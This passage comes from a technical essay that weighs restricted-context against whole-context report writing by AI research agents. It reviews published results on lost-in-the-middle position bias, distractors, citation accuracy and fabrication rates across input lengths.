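The agents with small contexts scored lower than GPT-5.4 up to 40,000 tokens. Sandlund concludes that they match it beyond that point, which is roughly true on average, although they were nine points behind at 160,000. They caught up because GPT-5.4's scores fell faster than theirs. Each length had only 30 questions, so if each answer is marked simply right or wrong, a score near 50 has a standard error of about nine points. Both GPT-5.4's early lead and the later tie are therefore uncertain.

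The models also differ in size and training, so the first two columns do not isolate the effect of context. The two Qwen columns come closer to doing so. In that comparison, the small contexts helped by seven points at 10,000 tokens, made little difference at 20,000 and helped by about 15 points at 40,000. But only one of the two Qwen models was fine-tuned to divide this sort of task.

That training seems to have been essential. Without it, GPT-5.4 and the original Qwen used the tools poorly and sometimes passed the entire question unchanged to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document more sensibly but created so many copies that a 100-question test cost over $300, and it still overcounted.

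The agents also have to know in advance what to record. One of Sandlund's training questions asks how many sections contain more sentences with a proper name than without. An agent that reads part of a section can't answer this, so the top agent has to tell it to report both counts for each section. On RULER, the fine-tuned model's score for finding the most common words fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Sandlund blames a method of combining results that loses information. If each agent passes on only its ten most frequent words, for example, a word that ranks eleventh in every part disappears, even if it is among the ten most common overall.

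This weakens the claim that totals require one large context, since agents with small contexts can produce them if each records the necessary information and a later step combines the results. Restricted writing usually has no such step. Each section's writer produces finished prose, and nobody asks it for the figures another section would need to calculate a total.

### What the published scores can and cannot settle

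Defenders of restricted writing can cite published DeepResearch Bench results. The table in *VeriTrace* includes LangChain's system with GPT-5, which has one final writer, and WebWeaver with Qwen3-235B, which writes each section from the evidence assigned to that section.

| Measure | LangChain, GPT-5 | WebWeaver, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 49.72 | 48.89 |
| Insight | 50.76 | 51.00 |
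| Overall report quality | 50.60 | 50.62 |
| Citation accuracy (%) | 34.74 | 78.25 |
| Supported citations per task | 22.44 | 166.73 |

The published version of *WebWeaver* gives its citation accuracy as 75.72%. If the figures are taken at face value, using a single writer raises readability by less than one point and lowers citation accuracy by more than 40 points.

But the two systems differ in almost everything, including the language model, search tool, planning and the form in which evidence reaches the writer. The model alone can greatly change the result, as WebWeaver's citation accuracy with different models showed.

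Readability scores also vary with the search tool and from run to run. A copy of the leaderboard published by Onyx, which makes a competing research system, lists LangChain's system with GPT-5 twice. It scored 49.72 for readability with a search tool called Gensee and 48.99 with another, Tavily. That difference of 0.73 points is nearly as large as the 0.83 between LangChain and WebWeaver. When VeriTrace's developers ran WebWeaver three times with a different Qwen model, its readability scores had a standard deviation of 0.41 points.

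The scores also depend on which model judges the reports. In May 2026, Du and colleagues replaced the judge and planned to re-score the original reports. OpenAI's research product scored 46.45 overall under the old judge and 47.84 under the new one in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), while Perplexity's went from 40.46 to 43.05. If these are the same reports, the change of judge alone raised both scores by more than the readability gap.

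The difference in citation accuracy is far too large to be noise, but it may have little to do with how many sources the writer had. LangChain's sub-agents condense the pages before the writer gets them, so a claim may already have lost its source or acquired the wrong one. The benchmark also gives a zero to tasks without cited statements, which would lower the average of a system that often omits citations or formats them unusually. The percentages also don't show how many citations each report contains. Dividing supported citations by accuracy gives roughly 65 per report for LangChain and 213 for WebWeaver, though this is only approximate because the benchmark averages accuracy over tasks. About 42 of LangChain's citations and 46 of WebWeaver's fail. WebWeaver's reports may therefore contain about as many bad citations as LangChain's, but many more good ones.

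These scores also don't test the main argument for a single writer. A report that gives the same figure as 40% in one section and 15% in another can have perfect citations, and a judge may still find it readable.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSynth-Eval*, come closer to testing it. They took 96 published research surveys and asked models to write an equivalent report from the papers each survey cites, so differences in search don't affect the scores. A judging model then checks each report against a list of facts, about 200 on average, adding a point for each one the report gets right and deducting a point for each one it gets wrong. More than a third of these items concern how the report organizes its material, for example whether a table comparing many papers has the right entries. The content of such a table depends on several sources.

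Systems that planned first and then wrote in stages did significantly better than models that wrote the report in a single turn. They made fewer false statements and followed the structural requirements more closely. This shows that writing in one pass is not the best way to compare many sources, but not that restricting context helped, since the gains may have come from the planning and extra steps. In many of these tasks, the sources would not have fit in one writer's context. The papers often came to more than a million words, while Zhang and colleagues put the context windows of most leading models below 256,000 tokens.

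## Whether models still overlook evidence in the middle of a long input

WebWeaver argues for restricting the writer's context partly because a model given a hundred sources will make poor use of those near the middle, which is known as the lost-in-the-middle effect. Researchers first measured this effect in 2023, on models that are now obsolete and inputs of a few thousand tokens. Later tests have found it in some models and tasks but not in others.

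### The 2023 experiments

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors, the most relevant passages a search program found that did not contain the answer. The 2,655 questions were real Google searches. The researchers moved the answer passage to different places in the list and counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

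These are the percentages of correct responses with 20 passages, along with two comparisons.

| What the model had | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in 1st passage | 75.8 | 59.9 |
| Answer in 5th passage | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| Answer in 10th passage | 53.8 | 56.8 |
| Answer in 15th passage | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| Answer in 20th passage | 63.2 | 60.1 |
| No passages | 56.1 | 48.3 |
| Only the answer passage | 88.3 | 76.1 |

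GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, and rose about nine points when the answer moved to the last passage. The scores form a U-shaped curve across positions. Claude-1.3's curve has a similar shape but is much shallower, with about four points between its best and worst positions.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it had no passages and answered from memory. The other passages may have misled it. It was also told to use only the passages, so if it missed the right one and obeyed, it would not have answered from memory. Claude-1.3 always did better with the passages than without them.

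The inputs were short by today's standards, with twenty passages totaling about 2,900 tokens. Even with ten passages, or about 1,500 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 61.2% when the answer moved from the first passage to the fifth. Limiting a section to ten assigned sources therefore does not remove the problem, because a model can still overlook the sources in the middle. Limiting the context reduces the problem only if the effect gets worse as the input grows. For the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the longer context window, the largest drop in accuracy was 16 points with ten passages, 22 with twenty and 23 with thirty.

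In a second task, the model received up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the long-window GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% when the target pair was in the worst position. That score rose to 100% when Liu and colleagues put the request both before and after the list. The same change hardly affected the results with Wikipedia passages, so a fix that works for matching strings may do little when a model has to pick out the right passage among similar ones.

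### Three proposed causes

Language models process text with a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and combines their information by those weights. It repeats this in many layers, each working on the results of the one before. In most language models, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so if the question comes last, the model has to process all the sources before it reaches the question.

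Backward-looking attention also favours the start of the text, because content from early tokens reaches the last token by more routes. In an untrained model that spreads its attention evenly over a three-token text, the last token draws a third of its content from each token in the first layer. It again draws a third from each in the second layer, but by then half of the second token's content comes from the first token. The first token's total share is 61%, against 28% for the second and 11% for the third.

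Real models also carry part of each token's content forward from layer to layer, which helps the end of the text keep its influence. If each layer in the example keeps half of the old content, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token now has the smallest share.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this U-shape mathematically for long texts and finds it in an untrained 24-layer version of the model Qwen2. Its broad outline remained after training. However, Chowdhury measured influence, meaning how much a small change at each position would alter the model's final state, rather than whether the model answers correctly. Chowdhury also does not regard the bias as insurmountable.

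Another possible cause is the position encoding, which represents each token's place in the input. The most common type, rotary position embedding (RoPE), works somewhat like a clock with dozens of hands turning at different speeds. The angles between two tokens' hands indicate the distance between the tokens, but a fast hand becomes unreliable once it has gone round many times. Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, calculate that in one typical configuration about 53 of 64 hands are still useful at a distance of 100 tokens, but only about 30 at 32,000. A model can therefore match a question at the end of the input more easily with nearby text than with distant text.

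Training data could also teach a model to favour the two ends. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to begin with the start of the list, while those trained to recall only the last few items favoured the end. Training on both tasks produced the U-shape in two versions of GPT-2. A version of Llama with a billion parameters still recalled nearly everything, but it began its answers from either end of the list.

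Researchers have therefore tested all three explanations, though mostly in small or untrained models, and the results suggest that the causes interact. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on data in which the answer was equally likely to be anywhere. These networks favoured the start, and the bias was stronger in networks with more layers. Position encodings that favour nearby text partly offset it. The U-shape appeared only when the answers in the training data were always first or last. This seems to conflict with Chowdhury's finding of a U-shape before any training, but Wu and colleagues' theory leaves out the mechanism that carries old content forward, and they measured accuracy rather than influence.

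The effect of position also depends on the model's design. In the 2023 study, Flan-UL2, which processes each word of the input using the words both before and after it, varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions of the evidence when the input was no longer than those in its training. On longer inputs, it too did worse when the evidence was in the middle. Salvatore and colleagues likewise found no bias toward the start of the input in a model that uses context in both directions.

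One possible remedy targets attention sinks, in which a model gives a large share of its attention to the first token even when that token means nothing. Salvatore and colleagues found that disrupting these sinks removed the preference for the start, but also made the models worse at recalling the whole list. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, compared four designs and found that sink strength and position bias changed independently. Their models had only about a million parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones, but it suggests that a new architecture without sinks could still use its input unevenly.

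### How the picture changed after 2023

Later studies did not always find the U-shape. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, note that studies with inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens found it, but a 2024 study with inputs of about 100,000 tokens could not confirm it.

To find out why, Veseli and colleagues tested open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and measured each input's length as a share of the window. The U-shape was strongest when the input filled up to half of the window. Beyond that, the advantage of evidence at the start faded, and the models did better the closer the evidence was to the end. This could explain the conflicting results.

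If the same rule holds for larger models, a bigger context window may not solve the problem. WebWeaver's evidence store averages 67,000 tokens, which would fill about a third of a 200,000-token window. That is within the range where models are most likely to overlook evidence in the middle.

Other results depend on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark which tested models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle of the input. But when models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle. This is likely because sentences at the beginning and end of a document often resemble each other, while those in the middle contain specific facts that tie them to their surroundings.

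The effect may be weaker still with realistic search results. The 2023 experiments moved the answer between good and bad positions, but in practice distractors also occupy the good positions, where they can do more harm. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), Cuconasu and colleagues found in 2025 that position makes little difference once this is taken into account. Shuffling a hundred sources that are in no special order might therefore help little on average, though the model could still miss whatever is in a bad position.

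Most of these tests use a single piece of evidence. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions that require two to four documents out of twenty. For example, one document might identify a person and another give that person's birthplace. GPT-3.5-Turbo and a smaller model generally did better when the necessary documents were adjacent than when distractors separated them. Prompting the models to reason step by step often raised their scores but did not remove the effect of position.

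This result matters more for reports than the single-answer tests do, since reports often combine sources. It supports restriction when the outline assigns related sources to the same section, because they are then closer together. If the outline splits them up, no section has both, which is worse than having them far apart. Baker and colleagues also replaced each document with a summary. Position then mattered less, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and the smaller model became less accurate overall, probably because the summaries left out necessary facts.

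### Tests on models from 2026

Models have become very good at finding one distinctive fact in a long text. In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all the leading models they compared scored perfectly or almost perfectly on the simplest version of this task at 128,000 tokens. Models still have trouble with longer and harder versions, as GPT-5.6 Sol's full-text results on RULER showed.

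The gap between simple look-up and harder use of evidence is especially clear in NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the evidence share few words. For example, a text might mention that a character lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris, so a search for "Paris" would find nothing. In November 2026, Zhang, Ping and colleagues published a method for correcting position encodings and tested it on NoLiMa and RULER. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens for NoLiMa and 4,000 to 64,000 tokens for a RULER task that hides one key among many similar ones.

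| Model | NoLiMa, unmodified | NoLiMa, corrected | RULER look-up, unmodified | RULER look-up, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 46.1 | 94.3 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1 | 25.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 11.5 | 24.1 | 89.4 | 95.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 18.6 | 35.6 | 66.0 | 85.1 |

The method runs the model twice. In the first run, it uses the model's own attention to rank the sentences by relevance to the question. In the second, it changes the position encoding so that irrelevant sentences take up less distance, which brings the relevant ones closer to the question. All the text stays in the context, so the method is a milder restriction and cannot remove a necessary source.

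The gains of 9 to 18 points on NoLiMa suggest that distance is part of the problem. But the method also blurs the order of irrelevant text, so some of the gain may come from weaker distractors. Scores on RULER's two question-answering tasks changed by at most about three points. The models are small, and even after the correction none answered half of the NoLiMa questions correctly.

Larger models can still overlook evidence in the middle of a long input. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev in October 2026. The first two generate text, while Jev chooses from a list of options. They used questions from BABILong, which hides short factual statements in the text of books, and grouped the results by where the supporting sentence appeared. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's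 accuracy was 80.4%.

These inputs were 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long, so the effect still occurs in recent models at lengths typical of restricted writing. Ten assigned sources of 1,000 tokens each, for example, would total 10,000 tokens. Duan and colleagues included two GPT-6 models in their main benchmark but not in this test, so the test does not show how the strongest current models behave.

Similar text around the target seems to matter at least as much as the target's position. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, four of them new releases. They placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of the input and filled the rest with other text. With 64,000-token inputs filled with solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro,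 still scored 32 percentage points lower in the middle than at the end, but the two scores differed by no more than four points for the other three new models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1).

With unsolved problems as filler, all four new models scored lower when the relevant material was in the middle of the input, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. With unrelated prose as filler, position had almost no effect on three of the five older models at any length. A collection of sources on one subject is more like the other two kinds of filler than like unrelated prose, which favours removing distractors over just shortening the input.

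However, this experiment moved the question, not the evidence. Other unanswered questions nearby may make it harder for a model to identify which one to answer, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept that their results might reflect this kind of interference. Report-writing systems rarely put the instructions in the middle of the sources. Each condition also had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

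Zhang, Huang and colleagues looked for seven established families of long-context tests in the developers' main results tables for the four new models and found none. The tables featured programming and web-browsing tasks instead, and a good score on those doesn't show whether a model uses its whole input evenly.

### Omission and invention

A model can overlook a source without making an unsupported claim. If the writer of the dam report misses the ecological survey and gives only the operator's figure, correctly cited, the report is incomplete, but its citation scores do not fall.

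Overlooking evidence leads to an unsupported claim only if the writer puts something else in its place. The writer might supply a flow figure from parametric knowledge or from a source about another dam, or it might write that nobody has measured the flow independently, which the survey contradicts. If it leaves the point out or states that it found no second figure, it has missed evidence but has not made an unsupported claim.

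Most position tests do not separate wrong answers from refusals to answer. The 2023 experiments counted both as failures. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) comes closer to measuring omission alone. Given only 50 short factual sentences, models used less of the material the later it appeared, and shuffling the sentences changed this only slightly. They used the end of the input least, rather than the middle, and the input was far shorter than most reports' sources.

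The mathematics experiment provides some evidence of gap-filling. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end, where many matches were probably coincidences between small whole numbers. The models often seem to have answered a neighbouring problem instead of leaving the answer blank or making up a number at random. The equivalent error in a report would be attaching a real figure to the wrong dam. Restricted writing should reduce such errors, provided the outline leaves the other dam's sources out of the section.

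The position of evidence seems to affect mainly whether a model finds it. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a simpler one about a fact it required, and most of the position bias in reasoning disappeared when the model had answered the simpler question correctly. A longer input may still harm a model that has found its evidence. A builder could try to make evidence easier to find without removing any, for example by putting the sources most relevant to the current section first, much as Liu and colleagues suggested for search results. Simply deleting the middle of the input would be a mistake. As *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out, text that a model uses poorly may still contain the answer.

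If restricting a model's context works mainly by keeping it from overlooking evidence, reports should become more complete, but unsupported claims should decrease only to the extent that the model was using them to fill gaps left by evidence it missed. WebWeaver's restricted writer scored somewhat higher on comprehensiveness than the writer with the whole evidence store, which fits this explanation. Fewer oversights would explain its higher citation accuracy only if the other writer was citing the wrong sources for facts it had failed to find.

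## Whether longer inputs make models invent more

A model that has found the right evidence in a long input may still use it badly. If extra text alone makes models less accurate, giving a model only the sources assigned to the section it is writing should help even if it would have found every relevant passage anyway. But lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more invention, and only a few experiments on input length measure invention separately from other errors.

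### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took problems that models can solve in short form and lengthened them with irrelevant filler. One task was to add up three of 50 variables, and other problems came from standard tests of school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and programming. They put the evidence, such as the variables' values, first, then the filler, then the question. This kept the evidence out of the middle of the input, where models most often overlook it.

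In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct. With 30,000 tokens of input, mostly essays, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B correctly recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. On the sums of variables, its accuracy fell from 96% to below 40% with only about 7,000 tokens of input.

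The essays might have distracted the models, so Du, Tian and colleagues also tried blank space as filler. In a stricter version, they masked the filler so that the model could not use it at all. The model had the same usable text as in the short version, but the evidence was farther from the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with about 30,000 tokens of filler.

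| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, masked | GPT-4o, blank | Gemini 2.0, blank | Claude, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.8 |
| School mathematics | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 | −6.0 |
| Multiple choice | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 | −67.6 |
| Programming | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 | −4.8 |

The losses with masked filler suggest that distance alone can harm a small model, which fits the explanation based on position encodings. But distance is not the whole cause, because Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20% and Mistral's by up to 17% when the researchers put the blank space before the evidence, keeping it next to the question.

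The larger commercial models did much better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost nothing on the sums and little on most other tasks, and Gemini improved on school mathematics. Claude's sharp drop on the multiple-choice questions is hard to interpret. It got about 15% correct, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. Claude's published results for sums and programming are identical at every length, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

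The recitation test behind the claim of "perfect retrieval" shows that a model can find the evidence when asked to, but not that it did so while solving the problem. Du, Tian and colleagues also didn't run this test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

Their printed example of a failure is not an invention either. In the problem, one variable is 100, a second equals the first, and a third is the second plus 46. After 25,000 tokens of blank space, the model correctly repeats these facts and works out that the second variable is 100. It then writes that it doesn't have this value and cannot solve the problem. A model that made this mistake while writing a report might leave out a figure or wrongly state that the sources do not give it.

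Du, Tian and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only the problem and the recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Shortening the context does not explain all of that gain, because the same procedure raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove. GPT-4o gained at most four points on two sets of questions about documents.

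This procedure also restricts the model's context, but the model chooses its evidence after it has had access to everything. A report writer could do the same by copying out the passages it needs for a section and then writing from those alone. A poor outline would then be less likely to make it miss a relevant source. However, the model must copy accurately, and any passage it overlooks in the first step is missing from the second.

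### Distractors and confident wrong answers

A report's sources confuse a model more than blank space does, because many of them cover the same subject. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) describes tests of 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published the code for its experiments.

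In one test, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked what the best writing advice from a college classmate had been. The answer was to write every week. Distractors were sentences that gave other advice, for example from a professor or a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer.

When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while the GPT models had the highest rate of confident wrong answers. The same long input can therefore cause omissions with one model and unsupported claims with another. In many of the wrong answers, the model repeated a distractor, attributing real advice to the wrong person rather than making it up.

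Chroma also compared long and short inputs on 306 questions about past conversations. The full history averaged about 113,000 tokens, and a shortened version with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better with the short version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, again mainly because they declined to answer more often when given the full history. Asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not include the dates.

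The size of this gap is weak evidence about restricted writing, because the people who prepared the short version knew which passages answered each question. Assigning evidence from an outline cannot be so precise, and ten assigned sources contain far more than 300 tokens.

### Asking about things that do not exist

An experimenter can measure invention directly by asking about something the sources do not contain, because any specific answer is then unsupported. With real documents, someone would have to check that the information is absent, which is slow and prone to error when there are hundreds of them. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this check with a method called RIKER, which creates the facts first and the documents afterwards.

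Software fills a database with invented people, properties, dates and amounts, and inserts them into templates for leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people appear across the documents, as they would in a real company's files. Since the database contains every fact, the software can generate questions with known answers and score the responses without a judging model.

Some of the questions are designed to have no answer in the documents. One type asks about a person or company that appears in none of them, using a name from the same pool as the names that do appear, and the only correct answer is that the information is unknown. Another asks for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that the model gets wrong. It can include misattribution as well as invention,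 since a model might take the pet deposit from another lease.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used this method on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The experiment processed 172 billion tokens in total, with inputs of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Roig used four settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each token is, and ran each setting eight times. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate, in percent, for some of the models at any temperature. A dash means that Roig did not test the model at that length.

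| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35 | 7.36 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84 | 22.08 | 33.15 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | – |
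| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67 | 53.89 | – |

Models usually invented more when given longer inputs. Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 had a higher fabrication rate at the longer length, and the median change was a rise of about four percentage points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented more there than at 32,000, with a median rise of about ten points. Of these 11, GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 had the largest increases.

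Seven models invented answers less often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Roig points out that three of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, also became much less accurate overall. A model that more often answers "unknown", or gives no usable answer, can have a lower fabrication rate without being more reliable. GLM 4.7 is a better counterexample, since its fabrication rate fell by about six points while its overall accuracy fell by only three. At 200,000 tokens, however, it invented answers to nearly half of the trap questions.

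Five of the 26 models Roig tested at 128,000 tokens stayed below 10%, and none of the 11 tested at 200,000 did. This comparison overstates the deterioration, because four of those five models did not support the longer input and the fifth, Qwen3 Next, rose only from 7.99% to 10.25%.

### How the choice of model compares with length

The differences between models were much larger than the usual effect of input length. At 32,000 tokens, each model's lowest fabrication rate ranged from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 78.27% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, a small model from IBM, with a median of about 25%. Switching from Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek V3.1 would reduce the rate from about 42% to 7%, even if the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Roig concludes that choosing a model well matters most and managing context length second. Temperature made less difference. Setting it to zero, as many developers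 do to make a model more factual, gave the lowest fabrication rate in fewer than half of the cases.

Neither larger models nor models that were better at finding facts reliably invented less. Llama 3.1 405B had an invention rate of 26.51% at 32,000 tokens, far above that of several smaller models. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of questions about single documents correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.37% of the trap questions and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.50%. A remedy that helps a model find evidence in the middle of its input may therefore do little to stop it from inventing facts.

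The later study is more reliable than Roig's first experiment because it used more questions. The first experiment had only about 11 trap questions at 32,000 tokens, so consistently failing one of them added about nine points to a model's fabrication rate. In that experiment, Qwen3 Next's rate was 40.9% at 32,000 tokens and 9.6% at 128,000, which would suggest that a longer input made it invent far less. In the later study, its rates were about 7% and 8%.

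RIKER doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction. In the collections that Roig described in 2025, the shortest input contained 110 documents and the longest 637, all from the same three templates. The longest input therefore had both more tokens and more leases that a model could confuse with one another. Limiting a model's context to assigned evidence also removes tokens and similar documents together, so the combined effect is the relevant one for someone building such a system.

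The input lengths are less well suited to the question, because Roig tested nothing below 32,000 tokens and a section with ten sources of 1,000 tokens each may need only 10,000. WebWeaver's evidence store, at 67,000 tokens, falls between Roig's two shortest lengths. The median model's fabrication rate rose by about four percentage points from the first of these to the second. If those results carry over, giving the model only a section's assigned evidence instead of the whole store would probably prevent some inventions, but fewer than one would expect from the figures for 200,000 tokens.

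Longer inputs also reduced accuracy most on questions that require several documents, such as how many leases a company has. When the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 82% on questions about single documents and from 93% to 61% on questions that combine documents. This weakens the case for whole-context writing, since a writer most needs all the sources when making totals and comparisons. But part of the fall is unavoidable, because counting 60 leases is harder than counting ten.

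### Summaries of two to ten documents

An older study comes closer to report writing because the models had to summarize documents. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, two to ten news articles or conversations and asked them to list the main points on a given subtopic. The documents averaged about 750 words each, so even the longest inputs were only about 10,000 tokens.

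A judging model compared each point in the summary with a list of the facts that the documents contained on the subtopic. Points that matched nothing on the list counted as hallucinations. By this measure, the models hallucinated between 20% and 45% of their points about news and between 52% and 75% of their points about conversations. As the number of documents rose from two to ten, the share changed by no more than about five percentage points for most models, though it rose by up to ten for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the models included, worsened more as documents were added.

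Belem and colleagues examined more than 700 points by hand, all from summaries of two documents, and found that most of the errors were statements that were too general to be useful or about the wrong subtopic. In the news summaries, at most 9% of any model's errors were fabrications. The high error rates therefore don't mean that the models made up half of what they wrote. The experiment shows that adding documents had little effect on the overall error rate, but it doesn't show how adding them affected invention.

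In a further test, Belem and colleagues asked models to summarize subtopics that the documents did not discuss, and told them to say so if they found nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. The models made this mistake more often as the number of documents grew, although the effect on Llama 3.1 70B was small. Like the RIKER results, this suggests that extra text mainly causes invention when the requested information is missing. A writer whose sources cover the subject may be affected much less.

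These models are now obsolete, and all the inputs were shorter than RIKER's shortest. The agreement is still useful because one experiment asked for single facts and the other for prose covering several points.

### Frontier models in 2026

Recent tests of the leading commercial models show where long inputs still cause errors, though they don't measure how often models invent things. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes recall, where the answer is in the text, from two harder skills. State tracking means following a series of changes to work out the final situation, such as where a ball is after many cup swaps. Pattern learning means inferring a rule or habit from many examples, such as a chess player's style.

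At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored close to the maximum on recall. (The recall tests included only some of RULER's tasks, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol did better here than in the experiment by Belcak and colleagues.) But on three of the state-tracking tasks, these models often did no better than a simple guess. Across the models in the study, scores on the two harder skills fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while recall stayed fairly stable.

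Most sentences in a sourced report depend on recall, so these results are encouraging for whole-context writing. But a report needs state tracking when its sources describe repeated changes. If a dam's budget went through twelve revisions and each source gives only the amount added or removed, the writer has to apply them all in order. The writer can't do this if the sources are split among sections, and is likely to make an error if they are scattered among hundreds of others. A short context containing all twelve would be safest.

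Some models wrote out every step and ran out of room for their answer. Others adopted a false rule. In one example from Yen, Mani and colleagues, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had to predict market movements from past data. It decided that the answer was always the last number in a row, because this was true of the first two examples it checked, and ignored the rest. A model that generalized from two of a hundred sources in a report would be making an unsupported claim, but the study doesn't report how often such errors occurred.

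Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, examined distractors more closely. They asked models to search a list of words for a run of consecutive words in alphabetical order. The list was either about 128,000 tokens of random strings or the words of real documents of up to 365,000 tokens. They then added eight decoys, each a run with one pair of words out of order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each model set to reason at length.

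| Text and decoys | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, decoys near the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, decoys near the answer | 93 | 68 | 56 |

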